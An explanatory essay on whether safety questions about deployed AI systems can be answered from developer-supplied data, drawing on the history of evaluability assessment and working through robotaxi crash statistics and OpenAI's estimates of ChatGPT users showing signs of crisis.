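# Whether safety questions about deployed AI models can be answered with the data developers provide

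## What it means for a safety question to be answerable

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both build large AI models and run them as products, so they hold most of the evidence about how those products behave. Regulators, researchers, parents and courts want to know whether the products are safe. Whether they can find out depends partly on the question and partly on what the company recorded and is willing to show. A question is evaluable if someone can answer it, to a standard stated beforehand, with evidence that exists or that they can obtain. American evaluators of social programmes developed this idea of evaluability in the 1970s, after years of expensive studies from which the sponsors learned little.

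A safety question is usually about a deployed system, meaning the model together with the instructions, filters, tools and interface around it. Testing the model alone can overstate the system's risk by leaving out filters that would catch bad answers, or understate it by leaving out features, such as a memory of earlier chats, that make bad answers more likely.

### Five questions in one

A parent or legislator might reasonably ask, "Is this chatbot safe for teenagers?", but an evaluator can't start work on that question because at least five different investigations would each count as an attempt to answer it.

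Some safety questions are about how often something happens, such as the share of conversations with teenagers in which a chatbot gives advice on extreme dieting. To answer this one, an evaluator needs logs, which are the developer's records of how people used the system and what it did, and a way to tell which users are teenagers. The evaluator also needs a definition of the behaviour and usually a classifier, which labels the conversations automatically, since no team can read millions of them. Finally, the evaluator needs the exposure, the number of occasions on which the event could have happened. Three hundred alarming conversations are 3% of ten thousand but 0.003% of ten million. Researchers cannot measure this rate with test questions they make up, because nobody knows how closely those questions resemble what teenagers type.

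A second investigator might want to know what the model can do, such as whether a determined fifteen-year-old could get a workable plan for something dangerous out of it. Logs are weak evidence here, because if they contain no such plan, it may only be that nobody has tried hard enough yet. The investigator has to question the model directly, many times and in many phrasings, preferably using a version with its safeguards turned down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of the leading AI companies, lists such versions among the things an auditor may need, because a model's refusal to answer doesn't show what it knows.

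It is harder to establish whether the chatbot causes harm. A finding that heavy users are lonely would not show that the chatbot made them lonely, because lonely teenagers may use it more. The evaluator needs a comparison group, either similar teenagers without the chatbot or similar teenagers using a different version of it, and needs to know how the teenagers fared afterwards, which chat logs seldom show. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two imaginary hospitals that install the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced the model in a randomised order and recorded each time a clinician overruled it. The other let clinicians use it wherever they found it helpful and kept only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can find out whether the model improved care.

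Another safety question is why the system behaves as it does. If it sometimes encourages teenagers to keep secrets from their parents, the cause might be the training data, the way the company rewarded answers during training, or a badly worded line in the product's instructions. To find out which, an evaluator needs to examine the training material and the model's internal workings, and ideally change one thing at a time and run the system again. An engineer needs to know the cause to repair the app, but a parent can decide whether to allow it without knowing the cause.

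Last, a school might ask whether a particular safeguard works, such as a filter on conversations about self-harm. Answering that requires a comparison of the system with the filter on and off, a statement of what the filter should stop, and a count of the harmless conversations it blocks by mistake. The choice of testers also depends on the aim, as Bogen (2025) points out in *Assessing AI* when discussing red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to expose its faults. Looking for unforeseen harms requires a broad mix of people who can test freely in realistic situations. Testing a known safeguard works better with specialists who know the behaviour they are trying to provoke, and perhaps with a fixed protocol.

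Dividing a broad worry into narrow questions risks missing the most important harm, because nobody may have thought to list it. Bogen places inquiries on a scale from exploratory to specific and warns against pursuing specific inquiries at the expense of broad ones, while granting that specific findings are better at moving people to act. An open-ended search can find things worth asking about, but it can't establish that a system is safe, because the broad question sets no standard for the system to meet.

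### Evaluability assessment

In the 1960s the US government set up programmes against poverty, bad housing and poor schooling, and then paid for evaluations of them. *Evaluability Assessment*, a primer by Trevisan and Huang (2003), reports that the evaluators found goals nobody could measure and activities with no apparent connection to the goals, and that they sometimes struggled to find out which official was responsible. Officials were still disappointed a decade later. In a speech in MITRE's *Proceedings of a Symposium on the Use of Evaluation by Federal Agencies* (1977), Gerald Caplan, then head of the Justice Department's institute for research on crime, said evaluation had "seldom furnished" the knowledge his agency's decision-makers had expected. He said their expectations had been exaggerated, while the evaluators' methods were cautious. He added that the agency did not often use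 the knowledge it did get, because by the time a solid study was ready, the staff, the law or the crime problem might have changed.

Joseph Wholey and his colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, proposed a cheap check before an expensive study of a programme. In Wholey's 1979 definition, which Trevisan and Huang quote, the assessor finds out what managers and policymakers expect and need to know, examines how the programme actually works, and judges how likely its activities are to bring measurable progress. The assessor also judges whether managers are likely to use the study's results. The check produces an agreed set of objectives and indicators, and options for changing the programme or how information about it is used.

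Joe Nay, an engineer who helped develop the method, explained it in a talk printed in the same proceedings. In *The National Evaluation Program*, he describes an assessor who works from two ends, the people in charge and the field. The assessor reduces the purposes of the people in charge to statements that somebody could check. In the field, the assessor writes down in the most mundane terms what staff actually do, then works out what could be measured there, how, and at what cost. The assessment consists of matching the available answers to the questions people have. Nay advised a designer with only two hours to spend one on each end.

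Nay also added two types of error to the two that statisticians already had, which were seeing an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. A Type III error is producing measurements of something that does not exist. An AI evaluator makes this error by scoring an age filter from its description in a policy document when the company never switched the filter on. A Type IV error is measuring something very well that nobody wanted to know, such as when an evaluator reports a chatbot's excellent marks in school mathematics to a parent worried about self-harm.

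The programme Nay described began after Congress demanded oversight in 1973 from the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, a federal agency that had awarded tens of thousands of local grants, mostly without evaluating them centrally. After talk of four or five big evaluations, for which staff proposed 122 topics, the agency instead commissioned short preliminary studies on subjects from citizen patrols to halfway houses. Nineteen were complete when Nay spoke. Each study team had to establish what was known, what people would need to know, and what could be known. Nay warned that evaluators forget the last of these and end up promising answers that the existing programmes cannot yield.

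Nay had ratings and follow-up interviews under way to judge how well the method worked, but no comparison with agencies that skipped the preliminary step. His estimate that about 35% of commissioned studies turn out really useful came from informal reports. Trevisan and Huang concede that an assessment can take a lot of time. Federal agencies used the method extensively in the late 1970s and early 1980s but only sparingly afterwards, and Trevisan and Huang repeat the explanation that this was partly because its champions had left government. The argument from cost has held up better. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency, says a rigorous impact evaluation typically costs between $500,000 and $1.5 million. Its assessors ask in advance how many participants would remain at the end of the observation period and whether a comparable group exists.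 NIJ then gets a written recommendation on whether to evaluate at all.

The recommendation need not be a plain yes or no. *Evaluability assessment* (Schmidt, Scanlon and Bell, 1979), an early manual for the method, sets out four steps. If the assessor finds that a programme cannot be evaluated as described, the assessor then constructs alternatives with different expectations, activities or information. Trevisan and Huang give an example from Georgia, where the state was paying to bring prominent scientists to its universities to encourage economic growth. The assessors found that the universities saw the programme as a way to raise research output, while businesses saw it as a way to get marketable products. They also found that a partnership could take 7 to 15 years to produce significant results. An evaluation after two years would have found no new industries, but that would not have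 shown that the programme had failed. The assessors recommended periodic check-ups for the managers and a comprehensive evaluation for policymakers.

Applying the method to a question about AI means asking, before anyone pays for a study, whether the claim is clear, whether the data are obtainable, and whether anyone could use the result. The claim that a model is "safe for teenagers" is too vague to test. A clearer version is "fewer than one in ten thousand conversations with users under 18 contain instructions for self-harm," and an evaluator can then check whether the logs record age. People skip the third question, which means deciding who would do what if the rate turned out to be, for example, one in five thousand. Bogen recommends that evaluators set the range of acceptable results before they run the test, which at least forces someone to think about how the result would be used.

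Srivastava and Sah write the same requirement as an inequality. Let *D* be a decision, such as keeping the product open to under-18s, and *E* the available evidence. Conf(*D* | *E*) is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports the decision, and τ(*D*) is the level of support that the decision demands, which somebody must set in advance and set higher where lives depend on it. The rule is to take the decision only if

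Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*).

When the confidence falls short, there is an "evaluability gap", and the honest options are to gather more evidence, postpone the decision or add precautions. The formula can't be calculated as it stands, because Srivastava and Sah leave open how to measure Conf, allowing anything from Bayesian probability to structured expert judgment. But it does show that two systems with identical results can deserve different decisions if the evidence behind one set of results is better. Srivastava and Sah treat evaluability as a property of the system, which seems too coarse, because it depends on both the question and the evidence. The same logs from the same chatbot can be enough to evaluate how often it gives diet advice but useless for evaluating its effect on eating disorders.

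### What a developer can supply

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of source that an auditor might use, including casual conversations with employees. Most of the information that matters for a safety question falls into seven categories. Developers withhold this information mainly because of security, trade secrets, privacy or cost.

| What the developer can supply | What the evaluator learns from it | Main reason to hold it back |
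|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | How it responds to inputs of the evaluator's choosing, with or without safeguards | Security: a version without safeguards would be useful to criminals |
| Model internals | What happens inside the model as it produces an answer, and how retraining changes it | Trade secrets: whoever copies the weights has the model |
| Logs | What people asked for and what the system did | Privacy of the users |
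| Documents | Instructions to the model, internal test results, incident reports, minutes | Trade secrets, and security where they describe defences |
| Training data | What the model could have learned, and from whom | Trade secrets, with privacy close behind |
| Staff interviews | How procedures work in practice, and what nobody wrote down | Cost: the people who know are busy |
| Time | Whether a result holds up when the evaluator repeats the test | Cost: a longer test can delay a release |

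These reasons are often good. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, describes an evaluator who suspects a system of discriminating in its loan recommendations. To check, the evaluator may need applicants' personal data, which puts at risk the privacy of the people the inquiry is meant to protect. Outside access can also endanger a company's trade secrets and its controls against misuse.

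A good reason not to hand over a file rarely justifies refusing all use of it. An evaluator can collect fewer records and obscure names before storing them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share. Companies still set the terms under these arrangements. They usually grant deep access through individual contracts that the public does not see, and they can influence the timing and scope of an assessment as well as what the assessor publishes.

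Researchers who work without a contract can query a public chatbot or collect its outputs, but NTIA notes that they may face claims for breach of copyright or of the terms of service. This risk can deter a cautious university from collecting evidence that is easy to access. Some commenters on the agency's inquiry asked for a legal safe harbour.

### Four forms of access

People who write about AI auditing have short names for the main arrangements, borrowed from software testing.

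An evaluator with **black-box access** can only send inputs and read outputs. For example, the evaluator might pose as a fourteen-year-old, ask the chatbot five hundred questions about dieting and count the dangerous replies. This access is enough for some purposes. According to NTIA, a researcher may need only the inputs and outputs to find out whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes.

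**Grey-box access** adds some internal quantities, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. From these, an evaluator may find a 3% chance that the chatbot will begin a dangerous answer, even if it never gave one in twenty tries. Brundage and colleagues also count the model's chain of thought as grey-box access. This is the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts, which companies often hide from users.

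**White-box access** lets the evaluator examine the model's internal activity and its weights (the numbers set during training), and retrain the model. For example, the evaluator might find a pattern of activity that appears when the user seems to be a child, suppress it, and check whether the answers become less careful.

**Outside-the-box access** covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, logs, documents and staff. An evaluator has this kind of access if they can read an incident report and then ask an engineer why an age filter was off for a weekend. Brundage and colleagues place training data under white-box access. Separating white-box from outside-the-box access is clearer because a company can grant one without the other, and they help answer different questions.

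The first three forms of access on the list are cumulative, each including the one before, and auditors divide them into finer grades. Outside-the-box access is separate from these. An evaluator with all of a model's weights still cannot work out how many teenagers used the product last month, and having all the logs may not be enough to work out why the model said what it did. According to NTIA, the degree of access required varies with the question. In the most demanding case, one group told the agency that auditors of advanced models need all the access a thief would have after stealing the model, because otherwise they would underestimate what the thief could do.

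### Missing, withheld and irrelevant data

When an evaluation fails for lack of evidence, the people involved tend to call for more transparency. That is sometimes the right remedy, depending on which of three obstacles they face.

The data needed to answer a safety question may not exist. Srivastava and Sah observe that most organisations deploy AI without recording what they would need to reason about cause and effect, so the evidence is permanently lost by the time somebody asks for it. For example, a chatbot company that never asked its users' ages cannot determine what share of last year's troubling conversations involved teenagers. It could estimate ages from the text, with errors of unknown size, or start asking now and answer the question for next year. Herbert Benington of MITRE told the 1977 symposium that evaluation has to be part of a programme from the start. Neither pressure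 nor goodwill can recover data that was never recorded, so developers need the foresight and money to collect it in advance.

A developer may have the data but withhold them. Negotiation or law can then secure access. NTIA points to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Partial disclosure is harder to deal with than refusal, because an evaluator who receives forty incident reports cannot easily tell whether there were forty or four hundred. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and consider it the main difficulty in the most demanding audits. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a developer that claims to have no figures is withholding them. An auditor can ask management for a signed statement or ask the engineer who runs the database the same question. Brundage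 and colleagues list both methods.

A developer may also share data freely that don't bear on the claim. This is Nay's Type IV error, and it is the easiest of the three to overlook because the developer has cooperated and the report contains plenty of data. The logs may come from adults when the question was about teenagers. The tests may have been run on the model without its filters, or on an earlier version. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat one component as though it were the whole system. They also warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the assessment can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the product. More data of the same kind will not help, so the evaluator has to find different evidence or ask a narrower question.

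Researchers can identify many unanswerable questions before starting work by asking what would look different in the data if the claim being tested were false. For example, a chatbot's logs might show the same long, friendly conversations and high satisfaction scores whether it was making some teenagers more isolated or doing them good.

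## Driverless cars: whether required reports show which system is safer

American authorities have made driverless car companies file reports since 2014, but nobody outside the companies can rank the firms by safety, chiefly because Waymo's competitors don't publish how far their cars have driven without a human driver. The evidence now supports a fairly confident answer about whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers, but only for Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and only in the cities where it has driven most. These gaps remain even though a crash is easier to recognise than a harmful conversation with an AI model, and the cars record nearly everything around them.

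### Disengagements in California

Until this year, California made every company testing self-driving cars on its public roads report its test mileage and number of "disengagements" each year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the law defined a disengagement as any switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Anyone could rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

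Disengagement reports are a poor basis for ranking companies by safety. Test drivers, following their employer's training, decided whether safety required them to take over. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would report more disengagements than one that told them to wait, though its testing would probably be safer. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies also chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies. The reports left out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as well as commercial service such as Waymo's paid rides. The California DMV, announcing the latest reports in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), wrote that they "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports could show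 a regulator what kinds of failure a company encountered in its tests, and where.

California abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies must now report their mileage, crashes, system failures and "immobilisations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to drive it away. Test fleets must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. The state defines hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, so these reports depend much less on how nervous the test driver is.

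### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required crash reports from named companies since 2021 under a standing order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, sets out the current rules. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. It has five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person was struck. Crashes with only property damage go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. Before June 2025, companies had to report many more trivial contacts.

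NHTSA defined a crash broadly so that companies would have few judgements to make, and even an unverified allegation triggers a report. But the company writes the account of what happened. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets a company ask the agency to keep three items from the public: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account itself. Tesla withheld all its accounts for most of a year, and Electrek reports that it was the only operator to do so. When Tesla released all 17 in May 2026, most of the crashes turned out not to be the automation's fault. In at least two, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, a person had been driving the car remotely, and one of these drivers had steered it over a kerb into a metal fence. Anybody counting crashes without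 the written accounts would have blamed the software for both.

The order doesn't ask for fleet size or mileage. Noah Washington, writing for Torque News, compared Waymo's 697 reported incidents with Tesla's 18, but these counts are almost useless for judging relative safety because Waymo's fleet is far larger. Comparisons that include mileage can also mislead. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed at eight times the human rate over 800,000 miles, using a human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles. At that rate, a human would have had 1.6 crashes over the same distance, while Tesla had about 13. The human rate Fortune used, equivalent to two crashes per million miles, is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes, which Waymo gives on its safety pages as 1.9 per million miles. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the rate at which an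 individual vehicle crashes is higher, at 3.3 per million miles. This per-vehicle rate is the right comparison for a count of one company's vehicles, and using it reduces the multiple from eight to about five. Some of the 13 crashes were probably also bumps that a human driver would not have reported to the police, but Tesla was then still withholding the accounts that would have shown how many.

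NHTSA says it doesn't collect mileage because the order is an early-warning system for defects. One crash can be enough to reveal a defect. In 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign. Investigators didn't need the fleet's mileage to trace the crash to a rounding error that had shut down the driving software less than 2.5 seconds earlier.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used the federal reports to examine whether driverless cars have different kinds of crashes from human drivers, a question that can be answered without mileage. Jang used a language model to sort the written accounts into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones, and single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. In the more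 serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into the driverless car about eight times as often as it ran into them. These results don't show whether driverless cars crash less often, because one type of crash can become a smaller share of the total when other types increase.

Jang also found that companies fill in the same form differently. When the front seat is empty, Waymo enters "none" for the driver, while Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" to find the driverless crashes of 2021 to 2024 gets 456 incidents, 455 of them Waymo's.

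### Four mismatches

Lin and colleagues argue that data collected for monitoring or compliance can fail in four ways when used to show that one system is safer than another. Their paper contains no new measurements, but examples of all four are easy to find in US data on driverless cars.

A construct mismatch occurs when the events counted do not measure the property claimed. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and left Waymo cars stalled in the road. A stalled car that blocks a fire engine is a safety problem, but it would not appear in a crash count. An exposure mismatch occurs when the denominator is missing, which is why 697 and 18 cannot be compared.

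Two systems' crash rates can differ because the systems drive in different conditions, which is a domain mismatch. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where its cars operate, and 1.95 on those in Phoenix. Two equally safe systems, one in each city, could therefore have crash rates that differ by a factor of three.

The fourth mismatch, of capture and governance, is that the operator's instruments and decisions determine what enters the record. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. An operator may also mislead. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her 20 feet. California withdrew the company's permit after claims that Cruise had paused the crash video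 before the part that showed the dragging. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to write down their assumptions on all four points in an "evaluation contract" before they interpret the data.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, the missing figure needed to calculate crash rates. An early comparison by its researchers, discussed by Lin and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023 and found a rate of crashes with a reported injury 80% lower than the human benchmark. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The current results cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

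| Type of crash, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The Waymo crashes are those the company reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human rate covers everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same counties, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. In the injury row, it also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

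The serious-injury row compares about three Waymo crashes with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms the severity, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. A few missing reports could therefore multiply Waymo's count several times, although ten more crashes would still leave it 78% below the human figure. Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash, with 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

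Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has no one inside who could be hurt. Jang says this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the reduction in crashes where an airbag inflates is just as large.

These results support the claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than the human traffic around them. They don't apply to snow, which is rare in all these cities, or to motorways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. They also pool years of software versions, so they can't show that the latest update is as good as the average. They don't show that Waymo is safer than a sober and attentive driver, or a professional one, because no public source records how many miles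 such people drive. Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of MIT in February as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one. That is still true if "equivalent" means the same trip at the same hour with a careful driver.

### Checking the operator's sums

Waymo is assessing its own safety, and it gains from a good result. Its staff choose the outcomes, the weighting of the human comparator and which incidents to exclude. Nobody else could have done the work, because only Waymo has the mileage data. However, it publishes the identifying number of each crash and the miles driven in each small area of the map, so that others can repeat the calculation.

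The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has since done its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compares crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles, with a human crash rate calculated from state crash records and federal mileage estimates. The researchers read all the companies' written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported a similar crash in an ordinary car to the police. They did this instead of adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash, and "maybe" counted as yes. Waymo had 64 driverless crashes by this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60%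 to 75%).

The comparison depends almost entirely on which incidents are judged to be crashes that a person would report. Waymo had 372 driverless incidents in the sample, and if all of them counted, its crash rate would be about 80% higher than the human one. The two rates would be equal if about 203 of the incidents counted, but Teoh and colleagues counted only 64. A misjudgement of that size seems unlikely, particularly as the police had been involved in only 16% of the incidents they rejected. The operator's wording may still have had some influence on their judgements. Jang's language model recognised only 7 of 26 crashes in which damage data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, because it tended to follow the operator's account.

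The choice of human benchmark matters nearly as much. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's overall crash rate only 35% lower than the human rate and its injury-crash rate about 76% lower, while Waymo's own figure for injury crashes there is 90% lower. Teoh and colleagues used a human injury rate of 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo used 6.71. The correction for unreported injuries explains some of that gap. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo used the busy streets where its cars drive. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate 3% higher than the human rate, but based on very few miles.

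The IIHS study analyzed the data independently, but its mileage figures came from Waymo. The result would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles and claimed 50 million, or had hidden about 139 crashes serious enough to involve the police, most of them with another driver who could complain. Insurance claims offer a further check because the injured party usually starts them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, but it also used Waymo's mileage. The remaining doubt about the figures is small, and an audit of the mileage records could remove most of it.

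### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are the outcome people fear most, and their rarity makes them the hardest to measure. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the driverless cars. Statisticians can work out how much that proves with a formula called the rule of three.

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a death, independently of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

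(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Fifty million miles without a death therefore show only that the rate is probably below 6 per 100 million miles. The US human rate is far lower, with a common baseline of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a fleet is no worse, 3/*n* has to fall to that level, which gives *n* = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate since 2014 at between 1.1 and 1.4, which would reduce the distance to between 214 and 273 million miles.

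Waymo has now driven about 275 million miles, but the rule applies only if there have been no deaths. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. After two deaths, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. Companies across the industry have reported two deaths in total to NHTSA since 2021, regardless of fault. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage still too low for a statistically significant one.

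Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, takes much longer if the advantage is modest. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower, then over a distance in which humans would cause *N* deaths, it will cause about 0.8*N*, with a standard deviation of √(0.8*N*). The difference of 0.2*N* can be distinguished from chance at the 95% level only when *N* reaches about 54, which takes 5 billion miles. Waymo could show a result for serious injuries much sooner because these are more common than deaths and its advantage is very large. It seems reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a system that causes so few serious injuries, but this inference would be wrong if a rare software fault killed people without first injuring many.

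The same arithmetic applies to comparing companies, once they disclose their mileage. In a letter to NHTSA in April, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location, one record per crash and an end to fully redacted accounts. In May, NHTSA declined to change the order, saying that it was "not currently" a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, however, and may take more comments then. California's new rules require mileage from both commercial and test fleets, so the first fair comparison may come from there. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a competitor on similar streets would have to drive about 4.5 million miles without an injury crash to show that it was no worse. Tesla's robotaxis had covered about 800,000 miles in Austin by February, and two of the 18 crashes in the federal count had injured someone.

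## ChatGPT: how many users show signs of a mental health crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT, but it relies on software to recognise a crisis from what they type. It has not released that software's error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figures are right even to within a factor of ten.

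### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of distress.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
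| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One person can show several kinds of distress, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The two suicide figures also have different definitions. The share of users leaves out people who hint at suicidal thoughts without stating a plan or intent, while the share of messages includes such hints. The share of users with any sign of suicidal thoughts is presumably higher than 0.15%, but OpenAI doesn't report it.

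ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% came to 560,000 people, the figure the Pulitzer Center reported, and 0.15% came to 1.2 million. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the same 0.15% to 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million. ChatGPT now has over a billion weekly users, which would bring the number to more than 1.5 million, but that calculation still uses the old percentage. Reports of OpenAI's figures also tend to omit its qualifications. The company wrote of "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* wrote that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent".

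OpenAI describes its method only in outline. Its staff wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what distress looks like in a conversation and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and a detection system flagged conversations that seemed to fit them. In a footnote, OpenAI says the system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appear at the same rate, in one message in 10,000. The company warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

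The announcement also says that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. That agreement bears on OpenAI's claim that the responses had improved, not on the accuracy of its estimates of how many users are in crisis. It doesn't show how often the detection system mistakes a novelist or a worried friend for someone in crisis. The agreement also isn't especially high. Two clinicians who each rejected half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, and 71% to 77% is about halfway from there to perfect agreement.

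OpenAI didn't publish the text of the taxonomies or the number of conversations it analysed. It gave no margin of error and no breakdown by age or country, and it didn't say how many of a user's messages must be flagged before the user is counted. The most serious omission is how often the system misses a real case or raises a false alarm. OpenAI also didn't say whether it corrected the percentages for these errors.

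### The base-rate problem

Suppose 100 out of a million messages show real signs of psychosis or mania, the rate OpenAI reports (0.01%), and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other messages. It will flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 harmless messages, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. The classifier labels 99.9% of messages correctly, but counting every flag as a real case would give about 11 times the true number.

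Statisticians can correct for this if they know two error rates. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, here 90%. Specificity, *Sp*, is the share of harmless messages that it leaves alone, here 99.9%. If *p* is the true share of real cases and *f* is the share of messages flagged, then

*f* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

where the first part is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

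*p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

With the numbers above, *p* is 0.00009 ÷ 0.899, or 100 in a million, as it should be. The numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, the flags and the expected false alarms, so a tiny error in the assumed specificity changes *p* a lot. In the next table, only the assumed specificity changes, while the 1,090 flags and the 90% sensitivity stay the same.

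| Assumed specificity | Expected false alarms per million | Estimated real cases per million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.89% | 1,100 | below zero |
| 99.90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99.91% | 900 | 211 |
| 99.95% | 500 | 656 |

Raising specificity from 99.90% to 99.91% roughly doubles the estimate, and lowering it to 99.89% gives an impossible result. Sensitivity matters much less. If the classifier caught 80% of real cases instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 100 to 113.

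If OpenAI's 0.01% is the share of messages its system flagged, the system must be far less prone to false alarms than this imaginary one. Its specificity would have to be at least about 99.99%, since otherwise the false alarms alone would exceed 0.01% of messages. Even at 99.995%, half the flags would be wrong.

The share of users is even more sensitive to false alarms, because each message a person sends could trigger one. Suppose a user is counted after a single flagged message, and the system wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Among people who send 50 messages a week, it would wrongly count about 0.05% as showing signs of a crisis, which is most of OpenAI's 0.07%.

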